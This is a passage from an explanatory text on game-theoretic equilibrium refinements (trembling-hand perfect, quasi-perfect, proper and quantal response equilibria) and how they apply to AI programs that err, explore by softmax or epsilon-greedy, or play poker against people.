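Suppose Player 1 intends Out but slips to In-C with probability 0.001 and to In-D with probability 0.009. Stopping earns Player 2 an average of 0.010 and going earns 0.003, so stopping is the best response. Stopping remains better if both probabilities shrink by the same factor, and Out is always best for Player 1. The profile (Out, stop) is therefore a *normal-form perfect equilibrium*. The same holds whenever a slip to In-D is more than twice as likely as a slip to In-C. But the profile is not subgame perfect, because after In, Player 1 would pick C and Player 2 should go.

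In the agent form, one copy of Player 1 chooses between Out and In, and another chooses between C and D. The second copy intends C but errs with probability ε, whether or not the first copy has erred. Player 2 then earns an average of 3 × (1 − ε) by going and 1 by stopping, so going is better for any ε below two thirds. Since stopping is never a best response when errors are rare, (Out, stop) is not trembling-hand perfect in the agent form.

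The two forms differ in what Player 2 can infer from a mistake. When Player 1 slips between whole plans, a mistaken In means that D will follow with probability 0.9. This is like loading the wrong program, which then carries out its own plan for the rest of the game. In the agent form, Player 1's slips at each decision are independent, so Player 2 can infer nothing about the next choice from a mistaken In. Such a slip is like a faulty connection garbling one command from a program that otherwise works. Only the garbled command is an execution error in the sense used here, so the agent form models execution errors better.

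Kohlberg and Mertens argued that splitting one choice into two successive moves is strategically irrelevant and should not change the equilibria. Manea replies that the split matters if players really do make mistakes at each information set. A player who enters by mistake can still pick C afterwards, whereas a player who chooses a whole plan by mistake cannot correct it.

A more serious objection is that the agent form requires players to keep trusting one another's rationality no matter how many mistakes they see. Van Damme describes how Selten himself raised a related doubt in 1978 with the story of a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. By backward induction, the store should never fight, but even people who accept the logic expect it to fight early on to frighten off later competitors. Other economists showed that fighting early is rational if there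 is a tiny chance that the store benefits from the fight itself. Philip Reny argued more generally that once a player has made an irrational move, the others can no longer take that player's rationality for granted. Likewise, after a program has made three strange moves in a row, its opponent might reasonably conclude that the program is defective, but the assumption of independent trembles requires the opponent to treat the moves as three unrelated accidents.

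### Decisions that training rarely reaches

A Nash equilibrium policy has to be optimal only at information sets that play reaches with positive probability. Similarly, a program trained to maximise its average reward may choose poorly at decisions that rarely come up, because they have little effect on the average.

Suppose Player 1 enters by mistake in one of every 10,000 games and would then pick C. Player 2 loses two points each time it stops instead of going, or an average of 0.0002 points per game. A million training games would give Player 2 only about 100 chances to learn the right action. Decisions that take several mistakes to reach are even rarer. If errors are independent and each has a probability of 1%, play reaches a decision that requires three errors once in a million games. Extensive-form perfection requires the best action there too, and it counts Player 2's full two-point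 loss no matter how rarely play reaches the decision.

The right action at a rarely visited decision can also depend on other decisions that have had just as little training. Suppose Player 1's program always takes Out, and at its untrained final decision it happens to choose D 90% of the time. Stopping is then Player 2's best response to that program. The two policies form a Nash equilibrium, and because Player 1 never enters, ordinary games between them would neither reveal the problem nor give either program the experience to correct it. Making the policies extensive-form perfect would require correcting Player 1's final decision, which would make going the right choice for Player 2.

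### Influence diagrams

Researchers who study the incentives of AI systems often draw games as *multi-agent influence diagrams* instead of trees. A diagram has one node for each chance event, decision and payoff, and arrows show what depends on what. An arrow into a decision means the player observes that variable before choosing. A policy gives a probability for each action in each *decision context*, which is a combination of values the player might observe. Decision contexts correspond to the information sets in a game tree.

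*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) introduced subgames, subgame perfection and trembling-hand perfection for these diagrams, and open-source software for computing equilibria. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the full definitions. The trembling-hand definition follows Selten's and sets a positive minimum probability for every action in every decision context. Because the minimums apply to each context separately, this is the agent-form version of the test. Hammond and colleagues prove that a profile passes in a diagram if and only if the corresponding profile passes in the equivalent game tree.

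Subgame perfection does not carry over so exactly, because a diagram can have more subgames than the tree. Part of a diagram can be a subgame if nothing outside it affects which policies are best inside it, even when the players inside cannot see everything that has happened. In Guess-the-Ace, the card, Player 2's guess and the payment form such a subgame. Player 1 cannot see the card, so Player 1's policy does not affect which reply to an offer is best. The only best response in this subgame is "not the ace", so subgame perfection does rule out guessing the ace in the diagram. If Player 1 could see the card, an offer might reveal something about it, so Player 2's best reply would depend on Player 1's policy and these parts would no longer form a subgame.

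Hammond and colleagues compare the three equilibrium concepts in a game between two warehouse robots. Robot 1 fulfils orders and can move quickly, at the risk of breaking something, or slowly. Robot 2 sees which speed Robot 1 chose and decides whether to patrol. Patrolling lets it repair breakages but costs energy and may obstruct Robot 1. The average payoffs, with Robot 1's first, are:

| | Robot 2 patrols | Robot 2 does not patrol |
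|---|---|---|
| **Quick** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Slow** | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

If Robot 2 always patrols, Robot 1 does best by moving quickly, and the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium is not subgame perfect because Robot 2 would earn 6 instead of 5 by not patrolling after a slow move.

Suppose instead that Robot 2 patrols only after a quick move. Robot 1 then earns 2 at either speed, so moving slowly is part of a subgame perfect equilibrium. Now suppose Robot 2 makes mistakes, failing to patrol with probability ε after a quick move and patrolling with probability ε′ after a slow one. Robot 1 then earns an average of 2 + 2ε by moving quickly and 2 − ε′ by moving slowly. Both mistakes favour the quick move, so the slow one fails Selten's test whatever the error rates. In the profile that passes, Robot 1 moves quickly and Robot 2 patrols only after a quick move.

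Moving slowly is also weakly dominated. Hammond and colleagues remark that the test rules out all weakly dominated policies in two-player games. This holds for the warehouse game, where neither robot acts more than once in any run, but it can fail when a player acts twice, because that player may choose a dominated policy to guard against their own later mistakes.

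## Whose errors a policy should allow for

When a player acts more than once, whether they allow for their own later errors can change which policies pass the test. The simplest example has one player, who chooses between Out and In. Out gives a payoff of 1, and In leads to a second choice between G, with a payoff of 1, and B, with a payoff of 0. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) adapts this game from a 1986 article by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens.

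If Player 1 never errs, Out earns 1, and so does In followed by G. If Player 1 intends G but slips to B with probability q, In earns 1 − q on average, so Out is better for every positive q. Extensive-form perfection counts a player's own later errors and therefore requires Out. It also requires Player 1 to plan G, in case Player 1 plays In by mistake.

In *quasi-perfect equilibrium*, a variant Van Damme introduced in 1984, players allow for others' errors but not for their own future ones. Player 1 then expects In to earn the full 1, so In followed by G is quasi-perfect, and so is Out. Blume and Meier find it odd that, if mistakes are possible at all, a player would risk one later instead of taking the sure payoff now.

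Preferring Out is right for a robot that sometimes loses commands, because Out earns it more than In, but a card-playing program whose moves always go through loses nothing by choosing In.

### Handing over the move

Allowing for one's own errors can also look foolish. In another of Van Damme's examples, Player 1 can keep the move or hand it to Player 2. Whoever has the move picks either a good action, which gives both players 1, or a bad one, which gives both 0. Player 1 always gets 1 by keeping the move and picking the good action. Handing over the move is weakly dominated because Player 1 then gets 1 if Player 2 picks the good action but 0 if Player 2 picks the bad one.

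Suppose, though, that Player 1 slips to the bad action with probability 0.02 and Player 2 with probability 0.01. Keeping the move then earns 0.98 and handing it over earns 0.99. Handing over remains better as both error rates shrink to zero, as long as Player 1's stays twice as high as Player 2's. Selten's test requires only one such sequence of errors, so handing over is part of an extensive-form perfect equilibrium. Quasi-perfection rules it out because Player 1, ignoring its own future errors, expects 1 from keeping the move and slightly less from handing it over.

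### The definition of quasi-perfect equilibrium

Pimienta and Shen (2010), in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, define quasi-perfect equilibrium as follows. Let σ be a fully mixed profile and h an information set that belongs to player i. For each action c at h, let W(c) be player i's expected payoff, once play has reached h, from taking c and then choosing optimally at each of their own later decisions, while the other players follow σ. The profile is *ε-quasi-perfect* if, at every information set, each action with a lower W than another action there has probability at most ε. The quasi-perfect equilibria are the limits of such profiles as ε goes to zero.

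The proof in the previous section used a similar quantity, V(c), but in V(c) the player's own later decisions also follow σ, including its errors. In the one-player game, V(In) is 1 − q and W(In) is 1.

Players must still plan how to continue after their own errors. Because σ is fully mixed, play reaches every information set with positive probability, and the condition on W applies at each one. In the one-player game, Player 1 must plan G even if they intend to play Out. So if a program following a quasi-perfect policy makes an error, it continues as well as it can on the assumption that it will make no more.

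Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is sequential, and, as with Selten's test in normal-form games, none includes a weakly dominated policy. Close enough to the limit, any action that the equilibrium policy uses has probability above ε, so its W must be the highest available. A policy that takes such an action at every decision is a best response, as a whole plan, to the others' fully mixed policies, so it cannot be weakly dominated.

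*Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) suggests using quasi-perfect equilibria for programs that play against people. An ordinary equilibrium policy can fail to take advantage of an opponent's blunder, as the silly reply in Guess-the-Ace does.

### Mertens's voting game

In the handing-over game, keeping the move also passes Selten's test if the analyst assigns Player 1 the lower error rate. *Two examples of strategic equilibrium* (Mertens, 1995) describes a game in which no choice of error rates lets the undominated policy pass.

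In their survey *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, Hillas and Kohlberg tell it as a story about two players who agree on what a decision should be and vote on who should make it. If both vote for the same player, that player decides. If each votes for the other, the right decision follows automatically. If each votes for themselves, a coin toss picks who decides, and the chosen player does not learn whether the coin or the votes picked them. Both players get 10 if the decision is right. If it is wrong, the player who made it gets 0 and the other gets 1.

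A player who is sure of deciding correctly should vote for themselves. If the other player votes for them, they earn 10 however they vote. If the other player votes for themselves, a self-vote at least halves the chance that the other player makes a mistake. Voting for oneself and then deciding correctly therefore weakly dominates voting for the other.

Now suppose that Player 1 decides wrongly with probability e₁ and Player 2 with probability e₂, and that e₁ is at least as large as e₂. If Player 2 votes for themselves, Player 1 earns on average:

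- 10 − 5e₁ − 4.5e₂ by voting for themselves, since each player decides half the time;
- 10 − 9e₂ by voting for Player 2.

Voting for Player 2 is better for Player 1 by 5e₁ − 4.5e₂, which is positive. If Player 2 votes for Player 1, Player 1 still does better by voting for Player 2, because that earns 10 instead of 10 − 10e₁. In any pair, at least one player is no more reliable than the other, so in every extensive-form perfect equilibrium at least one player votes for the other. In the only quasi-perfect equilibrium, both vote for themselves.

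In 1988, John Harsanyi and Selten wrote, citing Kohlberg and Mertens, that perfect equilibria, unlike sequential ones, avoid dominated strategies. This was wrong, and Mertens later remarked that all four of them "should have known better". He concluded that quasi-perfection was "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself". Farina and Sandholm describe this view as the consensus in the literature.

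The argument from dominance is weaker when players really make errors, because dominance compares policies on the assumption that players carry them out exactly. A player with a 1% error rate cannot carry out "vote for myself and decide correctly" exactly. If both players have that error rate but their votes go through as intended, each earns an average of 9.905 when they vote for themselves and 10 when they vote for each other.

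Hillas and Kohlberg attribute the difference to what the trembles represent. In Selten's version, they are actual mistakes. In Van Damme's, on one reading, they represent a player's slight doubt about what the others will do, and players have no such doubt about their own plans. Quasi-perfection therefore fits a program that executes its policy exactly but cannot predict with certainty what the people or programs around it will do. Extensive-form perfection is a better fit if the program itself makes mistakes in carrying out its policy.

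### Trusting oneself more than others

Blume and Meier propose a compromise, *perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium*, in which players allow for their own later errors but treat them as far rarer than other players' errors. Each decision must be a best response when other players err with probabilities η and the same player errs at other decisions with probabilities ξ. The analyst lets ξ go to zero while η stays fixed, then lets η go to zero.

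In the handing-over game, keeping the move earns 1 − ξ and handing it over earns 1 − η, so Player 1 keeps it. In the one-player game, Out earns 1 and In earns 1 − ξ, so Player 1 chooses Out. Blume and Meier believe theirs is the first concept to give the sensible answer in both games. They prove that every finite game in which players remember their own past has at least one such equilibrium, and they summarise what each concept rules out in a table like this one:

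| | Policies that are weakly dominated as whole plans | Actions that are weakly dominated in the agent form |
|---|---|---|
| **Extensive-form perfect** | possible (handing over the move) | ruled out |
| **Quasi-perfect** | ruled out | possible (choosing In) |
| **Perfect quasi-perfect** | ruled out | ruled out |

In is weakly dominated in the agent form because Out always earns 1, while In earns 1 or 0 depending on what the copy making the second choice does.

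Despite its name, the new concept is stricter only than quasi-perfection. It cannot also be stricter than extensive-form perfection, because some games, such as Mertens's, have no equilibrium that is both quasi-perfect and extensive-form perfect.

The compromise also requires each player to believe that its own errors are much rarer than the other's, and at most one of them can be right. A thoroughly tested program working with error-prone people could reasonably believe this, and the concept suits such a program well, but two equally unreliable robots would both be wrong to believe it.

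### A flawless machine against an erring opponent

Farina and Sandholm go further and assume that one player never errs at all. Their *one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium* (2021) is for two-player zero-sum games between a "machine" and an "imperfect" player. Let πₘ be the machine's policy and πₕ the imperfect player's. The pair is one-sided ε-quasi-perfect if it meets two conditions:

- πₕ is fully mixed and gives probability below ε to any action that is not part of a best plan against πₘ.
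- πₘ is an ordinary best response to πₕ, and may give some actions zero probability.

The one-sided equilibria are the limits of these pairs as ε goes to zero. Each is also a Nash equilibrium, and every two-player zero-sum game with players who remember their past has at least one one-sided equilibrium. In Guess-the-Ace, with the machine as Player 2, mistaken offers always have some positive probability, so the machine must answer "not the ace".

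A designer could instead model a particular opponent and target its weaknesses. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) warns that this is risky against professional poker players, who quickly exploit any weakness the program exposes in doing so. A one-sided equilibrium policy keeps the usual equilibrium guarantee against perfect opponents and also allows for mistakes by imperfect ones.

To measure the cost of computing such policies, Farina and Sandholm used six games. Three were versions of Leduc poker, a small poker game for research. The others were Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, liar's dice, and a poker endgame that the program Libratus had played in the match where it beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They allowed fewer bet sizes than Libratus had used, but the endgame still had 21.6 million possible endings. The times needed to find a policy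 for Player 1 in four of the games were:

| Game | Endings | One-sided | Quasi-perfect | Extensive-form perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leduc poker (largest)** | 98,956 | 8 s | 43 s | 1 min 36 s |
| **Goofspiel** | 13,824 | 6 s | 26 s | 56 s |
| **Liar's dice** | 147,420 | 27 s | 2 min 18 s | 11 min 2 s |
| **Libratus endgame** | 21,599,932 | 19 min 36 s | failed | failed |

Numerical instability in the solvers caused the failures. For Player 2 in the endgame, the quasi-perfect computation did finish, taking 11 min 52 s compared with 10 min 14 s for the one-sided version. Where both finished, the one-sided computation was about 1.2 to 5 times as fast.

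Farina and Sandholm then tested whether the one-sided policy earned more against weak opponents than ordinary equilibrium policies from two commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX. The opponents were successive policies from 10,000 rounds of a self-play algorithm that gradually approaches equilibrium, so the early ones were easy to beat and the late ones were nearly perfect. The one-sided policy usually earned more, but in liar's dice the ordinary policies did better against some opponents. The CPLEX comparison in the Libratus endgame is also doubtful because the CPLEX policies there were not exact solutions.

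These opponents' bad choices came from their policies, not from execution errors, so the experiment shows that refinement can help against poorly trained programs. Farina and Sandholm call it a "smoke test" and say it does not prove an advantage against people. They also report that refined policies took ten to a hundred times as long to compute as ordinary ones. In earlier experiments by other researchers on small games, excluding dominated policies had worked as well as trembling-hand refinements with a fraction of the computation.

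A policy that assumes the machine never errs can choose badly after the machine does err. Suppose the machine is Player 1 in the one-player game, with a passive opponent who pays the winnings so that the game is zero-sum. Out followed by B is then a one-sided equilibrium policy, because the machine never expects to reach the second choice. If a fault makes the machine play In, it then chooses B and earns 0, whereas a quasi-perfect policy would choose G.

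Farina and Sandholm themselves warn against using the concept outside zero-sum games, where it can allow empty threats like the incumbent's price war in the previous section. In their example, the human threatens to answer the machine's move with an action that makes both players lose 1, so the machine stops and earns 0 instead of 1. The equilibrium satisfies the concept because the machine is assumed never to continue by mistake, so the human loses nothing by making the threat.

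Traffic, negotiation and shared warehouse work are not zero-sum, so an AI system in those settings could give in to a threat that would hurt both sides and that its opponent has no reason to carry out. Such a threat can't arise in a zero-sum game, because no action in one hurts both players.

### Allowing only for mistakes already seen

*Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) objects that all these concepts assume too many mistakes. If an opponent makes one strange move, it seems extreme to conclude that they might make every other mistake too. An *observable perfect equilibrium* instead assumes that the opponent is playing as rationally as possible given what they have visibly done. In the perturbed games, the opponent must take the observed action with a small positive probability, summed over all the private information they might have. The analyst forces no other errors, and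 the program can compute a new policy after each surprising move.

Ganzfried illustrates the concept with a poker game. Player 1 receives a winning or a losing hand with equal probability, and only Player 1 knows which. Each player puts in $0.50, Player 1 bets $0, $1 or $2, and Player 2 calls or folds. In equilibrium, Player 1 never bets $1, and Player 2 may plan to call such a bet with any probability α from 1/2 to 2/3.

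Compared with Player 1's best alternative, a $1 bet costs 2/3 − α dollars with a winning hand and 2α − 1 dollars with a losing one. Suppose Player 1 must occasionally bet $1 but can choose which hand to do it with. If α is below 5/9, the mistake costs less with a losing hand, so Player 1 makes it only with that hand, and Player 2 should always call. If α is above 5/9, Player 1 makes it only with a winning hand, and Player 2 should always fold. The only stable value is 5/9, where either mistake costs Player 1 about 11 cents.

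According to Ganzfried, extensive-form perfect, quasi-perfect and one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium all require α to be 2/3 instead. That result depends on using the same minimum probability for a $1 bet with either hand, but Selten's definition allows the minimums to differ. If the minimum is twice as high with the winning hand, Player 2 earns the same by calling as by folding, and every α from 1/2 to 2/3 passes Selten's test.

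Whether Player 2 does better calling with probability 5/9 or 2/3 also depends on the opponent. If an opponent bets $1 by mistake equally often with both hands, calling with probability 2/3 earns Player 2 about 6 cents more per mistaken bet than calling with probability 5/9. If the opponent makes this mistake only with winning hands, 5/9 is better by about 11 cents. Ganzfried recommends using data on the opponent's habits when available, and offers the new concept for when they are not. The concept suits a program that executes its policy exactly, can recompute it during play, and faces a strong opponent who has made an isolated mistake. Against a faulty machine that has just made one random move, expecting further random moves may be more realistic.

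Ganzfried sees no reason to limit observable perfection to zero-sum games. But in Farina and Sandholm's threat example, the machine moves first, before anyone has made a visible mistake. Observable perfection then requires only Nash equilibrium, so the machine may still give in to the threat.

### Copies of the same program

Developers often train a program against copies of itself, and a company may run many copies of one program together. If the copies run on similar hardware, each should expect the others to err about as often as it does. A one-sided equilibrium is then inconsistent, because it treats only one of two identical programs as flawless. In Mertens's voting game, two copies that follow the quasi-perfect equilibrium vote for themselves, because each treats its own decision as more reliable than the other's. Under extensive-form perfection with equal error rates, they vote for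 each other, which earns more if they make errors. If they make none, both ways of voting earn the same.

Blume and Meier suggest, as a topic for future research, an extension that could cover a group of copies working among people. Players who "share an identity", such as the agents of one organisation, could treat errors within the group as far less likely than errors by outsiders. Each copy would then trust the other copies as much as it trusts itself, while still allowing for mistakes by people.

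## How the probabilities of different errors change the result

### Adding an action that nobody would choose

Selten's definition lets the analyst make some slips far more likely than others. As a result, whether an equilibrium passes can depend on actions that no sensible player would ever take. Roger Myerson raised this objection in 1978 with the following game, which Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, reproduces:

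| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| **B** | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

In the game without B and R, the profile (M, C) is a Nash equilibrium in which both players earn 0. It fails Selten's test because Player 1 does better with T than with M if Player 2 has any chance of slipping from C to L.

With B and R added, T earns an average of 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08 if Player 2 intends C but slips to L and to R with probability 0.01 each. M earns −0.07, so M is the best response. The game is symmetric, so C is Player 2's best response to the same slips by Player 1. This remains true as the slips become rarer, provided the slip to R stays more than half as likely as the slip to L. The equilibrium (M, C) therefore passes the test in the larger game, although both players would earn 1 at (T, L).

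The added actions are only weakly dominated, because B and M give the same payoff against R. Lowering the payoffs at (B, R) from −7 to −8 makes both added actions strictly dominated and leaves the rest of the argument unchanged.

Lecture notes from KTH in Stockholm (2013) illustrate the same point by adding a strictly dominated action to an entry game. A newcomer who stays out earns 1 and leaves the incumbent with 3. If the newcomer enters, both earn 2 if the incumbent gives way and 0 if it fights. The added action is for the newcomer to shoot itself in the foot, which always pays it −4 and pays the incumbent 1 for fighting and 0 for giving way. If the newcomer enters by mistake with probability p and shoots itself in the foot with probability q, these mistakes add 2p to the incumbent's expected payoff if it gives way and q if it fights. The empty threat to fight therefore passes the trembling-hand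 test whenever q is more than twice p.

A software agent's interface usually offers many commands that the agent has no reason to use. Under Selten's definition, adding another such command could allow policies that previously failed the test to pass it.

### Proper equilibrium

Myerson's remedy was to require costlier mistakes to be much rarer than cheaper ones. A profile σ is *ε-proper* if it is fully mixed and, for every player i and every two actions a and a′,

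uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) < uᵢ(a′, σ₋ᵢ) implies σᵢ(a) ≤ ε σᵢ(a′).

A *proper equilibrium* is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to zero. In such a profile, any action that is not a best response has probability at most ε, so every proper equilibrium is also trembling-hand perfect. Myerson (1978) showed in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* that every finite game has at least one proper equilibrium and that some perfect equilibria are not proper.

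In Myerson's table, (M, C) is one of these. When Player 1 intends M, slipping to R lowers Player 2's payoff by about 7, while slipping to L barely changes it. If the slip to L has probability p, the slip to R can have probability at most εp. T then earns at least p − 2εp more than M, which is positive for any ε below one half, so M is not a best response. Only (T, L) remains. In the entry game, shooting itself in the foot lowers the newcomer's payoff by 5, while entering lowers it by 1 if the incumbent fights. Mistaken entry must therefore be much more likely than the other mistake, so the incumbent should give way.

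The existence proof resembles Selten's but restricts the players differently. Ganzfried describes a version in which a player with three actions must divide probability between them in the proportions 1, ε and ε², in any order, or use a mixture of such divisions. To maximize their payoff, the player gives the largest share to the best action and the smallest to the worst. With ε = 0.01, the three probabilities are about 99%, 0.99% and 0.0099%. The permitted policies again form a closed, bounded and convex set, so the same fixed-point and compactness arguments apply.

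Properness can also determine how a player should randomise. Suppose Player 1 hides a penny heads up or tails up, and Player 2 can either try to win it by guessing correctly or just grab it. Player 2 grabs it in every equilibrium, so how Player 1 hides it makes no difference, and every way of hiding it passes Selten's test. But if Player 1 favours heads, guessing "tails" is a worse mistake for Player 2 than guessing "heads", so properness requires it to be much rarer. Player 1 should then hide the penny tails up, which contradicts favouring heads. The same argument rules out favouring tails, so the only proper strategy for Player 1 is to hide the penny each way half the time.

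The definition uses only the ranking of mistakes by lost payoff, so a tiny difference in payoff has the same effect as a large one. In the earlier game where Player 1 slips between whole plans, (Out, stop) passed because a slip to In-D could be much more likely than a slip to In-C. The two plans earn the same if Player 2 stops, and In-D is worse only because Player 2 might go by mistake, the chance of which shrinks to zero. Properness still requires In-D to be far less likely than In-C, which makes going Player 2's best response and rules out (Out, stop). Van Damme proved that a proper equilibrium of the normal form corresponds to a quasi-perfect equilibrium of the game tree.

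The result changes again if the ranking applies to single actions at each information set instead of whole plans. In the one-player game from the previous section, Out-G, Out-B and In-G all earn 1, so ranking whole plans allows In followed by G. Ganzfried shows that ranking the actions separately requires Out, as extensive-form perfection does. (Efficient algorithms exist for both versions in two-player zero-sum games.)

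Even with properness, adding a strictly dominated action can change the result. In the earlier game, Player 2 gets 1 from L and 0 from M. Player 1 gets 1 from T against either action, but gets 1 from B against L and 0 against M, so only (T, L) is perfect. If Player 2 also has a strictly dominated action R that gives 0.5, and Player 1 gets 0 from T and 1 from B against R, the result changes. Playing R by mistake lowers Player 2's payoff less than playing M does, so properness requires R to be a far more likely mistake than M. Player 1 then does better with B, and the only proper equilibrium is (B, L).

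This is not necessarily a defect. If an interface gains a button that people often press by accident, the programs that work with those people should be designed to handle those presses. Myerson's table is troubling because the equilibrium survives only if a player makes a disastrous slip about as often as a harmless one. That is realistic for some faults. For example, a connection that drops commands at random drops important ones as often as unimportant ones.

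In games with three or more players, properness compares only the mistakes of the same player. *Extended Proper Equilibrium* adds comparisons between players, so that a mistake that doesn't lower the payoff of the player who makes it is more likely than another player's mistake that does. This makes sense if all players are similarly careful, but a new robot could easily make errors that lower its payoff less often than an old robot makes harmless ones.

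### Why costlier mistakes might be rarer

*Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) argues that Myerson's definition does not justify its central assumption, that players make severe mistakes less often than mild ones, since the players have no part in deciding how often they err.

Serious mistakes may be less likely than minor ones because care takes effort. In *Control Costs*, van Damme (1991) assumes that players can reduce their mistakes only by putting more effort into controlling their actions, and asks which equilibria survive as the effort required becomes very small. Selten had suggested the idea. *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* describes a similar model, in which a player tries harder to avoid serious mistakes but never eliminates them. Software designers similarly require confirmation before deleting a file but not before opening one.

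The form of the control cost determines how much rarer larger mistakes are than smaller ones. Suppose a player chooses each action a with probability p(a), and −κ ln p(a), summed over all actions, is subtracted from the player's payoff. Eliminating a mistake completely would make this penalty infinite. For small κ, the player makes a mistake that loses x with a probability of about κ/x. If κ is 0.01, a mistake that loses 1 happens about 1% of the time, and a mistake that loses 7 about 0.14% of the time. The first remains about seven times as likely as the second however small κ becomes, whereas properness requires this ratio to grow without limit.

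Van Damme also describes a cost proposed by Stahl in 1990. A player who makes no effort chooses every action equally often, and any other policy has a cost that depends on how much it reduces *entropy*, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely. If the cost is proportional to the reduction, the player maximises

Σ p(a) u(a) − τ Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where u(a) is the average payoff from action a and τ is the price of control. The solution is to choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(u(a)/τ). This rule is the *softmax*, and many AI programs use it to choose their actions.

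### Quantal response equilibrium

A softmax player's choices depend on the payoffs, which depend on what the other players do, and they may be using the same rule. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, all these probabilities are consistent with each other. For every player i and action a,

πᵢ(a) = exp(λ uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(λ uᵢ(b, π₋ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all of player i's actions b. The number λ, called the *precision*, is 1/τ. At λ = 0, players choose completely at random, and as λ grows they concentrate on the best actions. Economists use the concept to describe people's behaviour in experiments. *Quantal Response Methods for Equilibrium Selection in Normal Form Games* explains its connections to van Damme's control costs and to equilibrium refinements.

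Garrido-Merchán points out that the formula also describes a resting point of a common training method, in which several programs learn together and each chooses its actions by softmax. Suppose a program has three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0. It takes the best action with probability 0.506 at a precision of 1, and 0.993 at a precision of 10. At the higher precision, it takes the worst action about 148 times less often than the middle one. This ratio grows without limit as precision increases, which closely resembles Myerson's condition.

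Garrido-Merchán concludes that the two standard ways of exploring correspond to different equilibrium refinements. Uniform ε-greedy exploration, which makes all mistakes equally likely, corresponds to trembling-hand perfection, while softmax exploration, which makes mistakes less likely the more they reduce the agent's payoff, corresponds to properness.

In Myerson's table, whether play can stay at (M, C) depends on how the programs make errors. An ε-greedy program takes each of the three actions at random with probability ε/3. If the two programs currently rate M and C highest, T earns Player 1 −8ε/3 and M earns −7ε/3. Neither program gains by switching, so they can stay at (M, C), which is perfect but not proper. Under softmax, L earns Player 2 almost as much as C, while R earns about 7 less. Player 2 therefore plays L much more often than R, which makes T attractive to Player 1, so (M,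 C) cannot be the limit as errors become rare.

### A game where softmax play fails the test

Softmax exploration does not always lead to a perfect equilibrium. Since every proper equilibrium is perfect, it does not always lead to a proper one either. The game below is a counterexample. It is Garrido-Merchán's example with one payoff changed, so that Player 2 earns 0 instead of 1 at (b, d).

| | c | d |
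|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 2 should choose c. Player 1 earns 1 from b whatever Player 2 does, and earns 1 from a if Player 2 plays c but less if Player 2 slips to d. So (b, c) is the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, and therefore the only proper equilibrium.

In the quantal response equilibrium, Player 2 plays d with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ)). Call this probability q. Player 1 earns 1 − q from a and 1 from b, so it plays a with probability 1/(1 + exp(λq)). The results at several levels of precision are:

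| Precision λ | Probability of d | Probability of a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.433 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.441 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.492 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.4999 |

Player 1 always plays a at least about 43% of the time. As Player 2 becomes more precise, d becomes exponentially rarer, and the expected loss from choosing a shrinks equally fast. Player 1's precision grows too slowly to compensate, because λq tends to zero. In the limit, Player 1 plays a and b with equal probability. This is a Nash equilibrium, since both actions earn 1 against c, but it fails Selten's test because a is weakly dominated.

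The softmax makes one action at least k times rarer than another only if λ times the difference in their payoffs is at least ln k. If the payoff loss from a slip stays fixed, as with Player 2's slip to d, the product eventually reaches ln k for any k as λ grows. But if the loss depends on another player's slip, it can shrink toward zero faster than λ grows. Myerson's condition would still require Player 1 to play action a far less often than action b, however small the difference in their payoffs.

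This agrees with McKelvey and Palfrey's *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995). They proved that quantal response equilibria approach a subset of the Nash equilibria as the errors vanish. They also found that the softmax version selects a unique equilibrium in "generic" games, meaning those without special coincidences such as exact ties. Neither result implies that the limit is a perfect equilibrium.

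The example depends on the tie between a and b against c. If a earned 0.99 against c instead of 1, Player 1 would play a about 47% of the time at a precision of 10, but only about 0.005% of the time at a precision of 1000. However, success-or-failure rewards often produce exact ties.

The limit also depends on both players having the same precision. If Player 2's precision stays at 5 while Player 1's rises to 1000, Player 1 plays *a* only about 0.1% of the time. Player 1 converges to *b* only if their precision grows roughly exponentially in Player 2's. Designers don't normally set precision schedules this way.

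The same problem arises without the softmax formula. With the logarithmic control costs described above, Player 2 plays d with probability of about κ, and Player 1 plays a about 38% of the time in the limit. Again, Player 1's mistake lowers their payoff so little that avoiding it is not worth the control cost.

Separating the intended action from the errors solves the problem. Suppose each program takes its exact best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws from a softmax with a fixed precision of 5. Player 2 then plays d with positive probability, 0.0067ε. Player 1's best action is b for every ε above zero, so the limit as ε approaches zero is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

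### How strongly ε-greedy exploration favours the better action

Garrido-Merchán's claim about ε-greedy exploration is better supported. If the programs have the exact value of each action and settle into a stable profile, each action that is not a best response has a probability below ε. Such profiles are ε-perfect, so their limits as ε goes to zero are trembling-hand perfect. In the game above, Player 2 plays d with probability ε/2, which makes b better than a for every positive ε. This result depends on play settling down, and in games like rock-paper-scissors the programs may keep changing their preferred actions indefinitely.

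A program that learns from experience has to estimate the values of a and b, and b earns on average only ε/2 more per round. At ε = 0.01 that is 0.005. The two actions earn different amounts only when Player 2 plays d, which happens on average once in 200 rounds.

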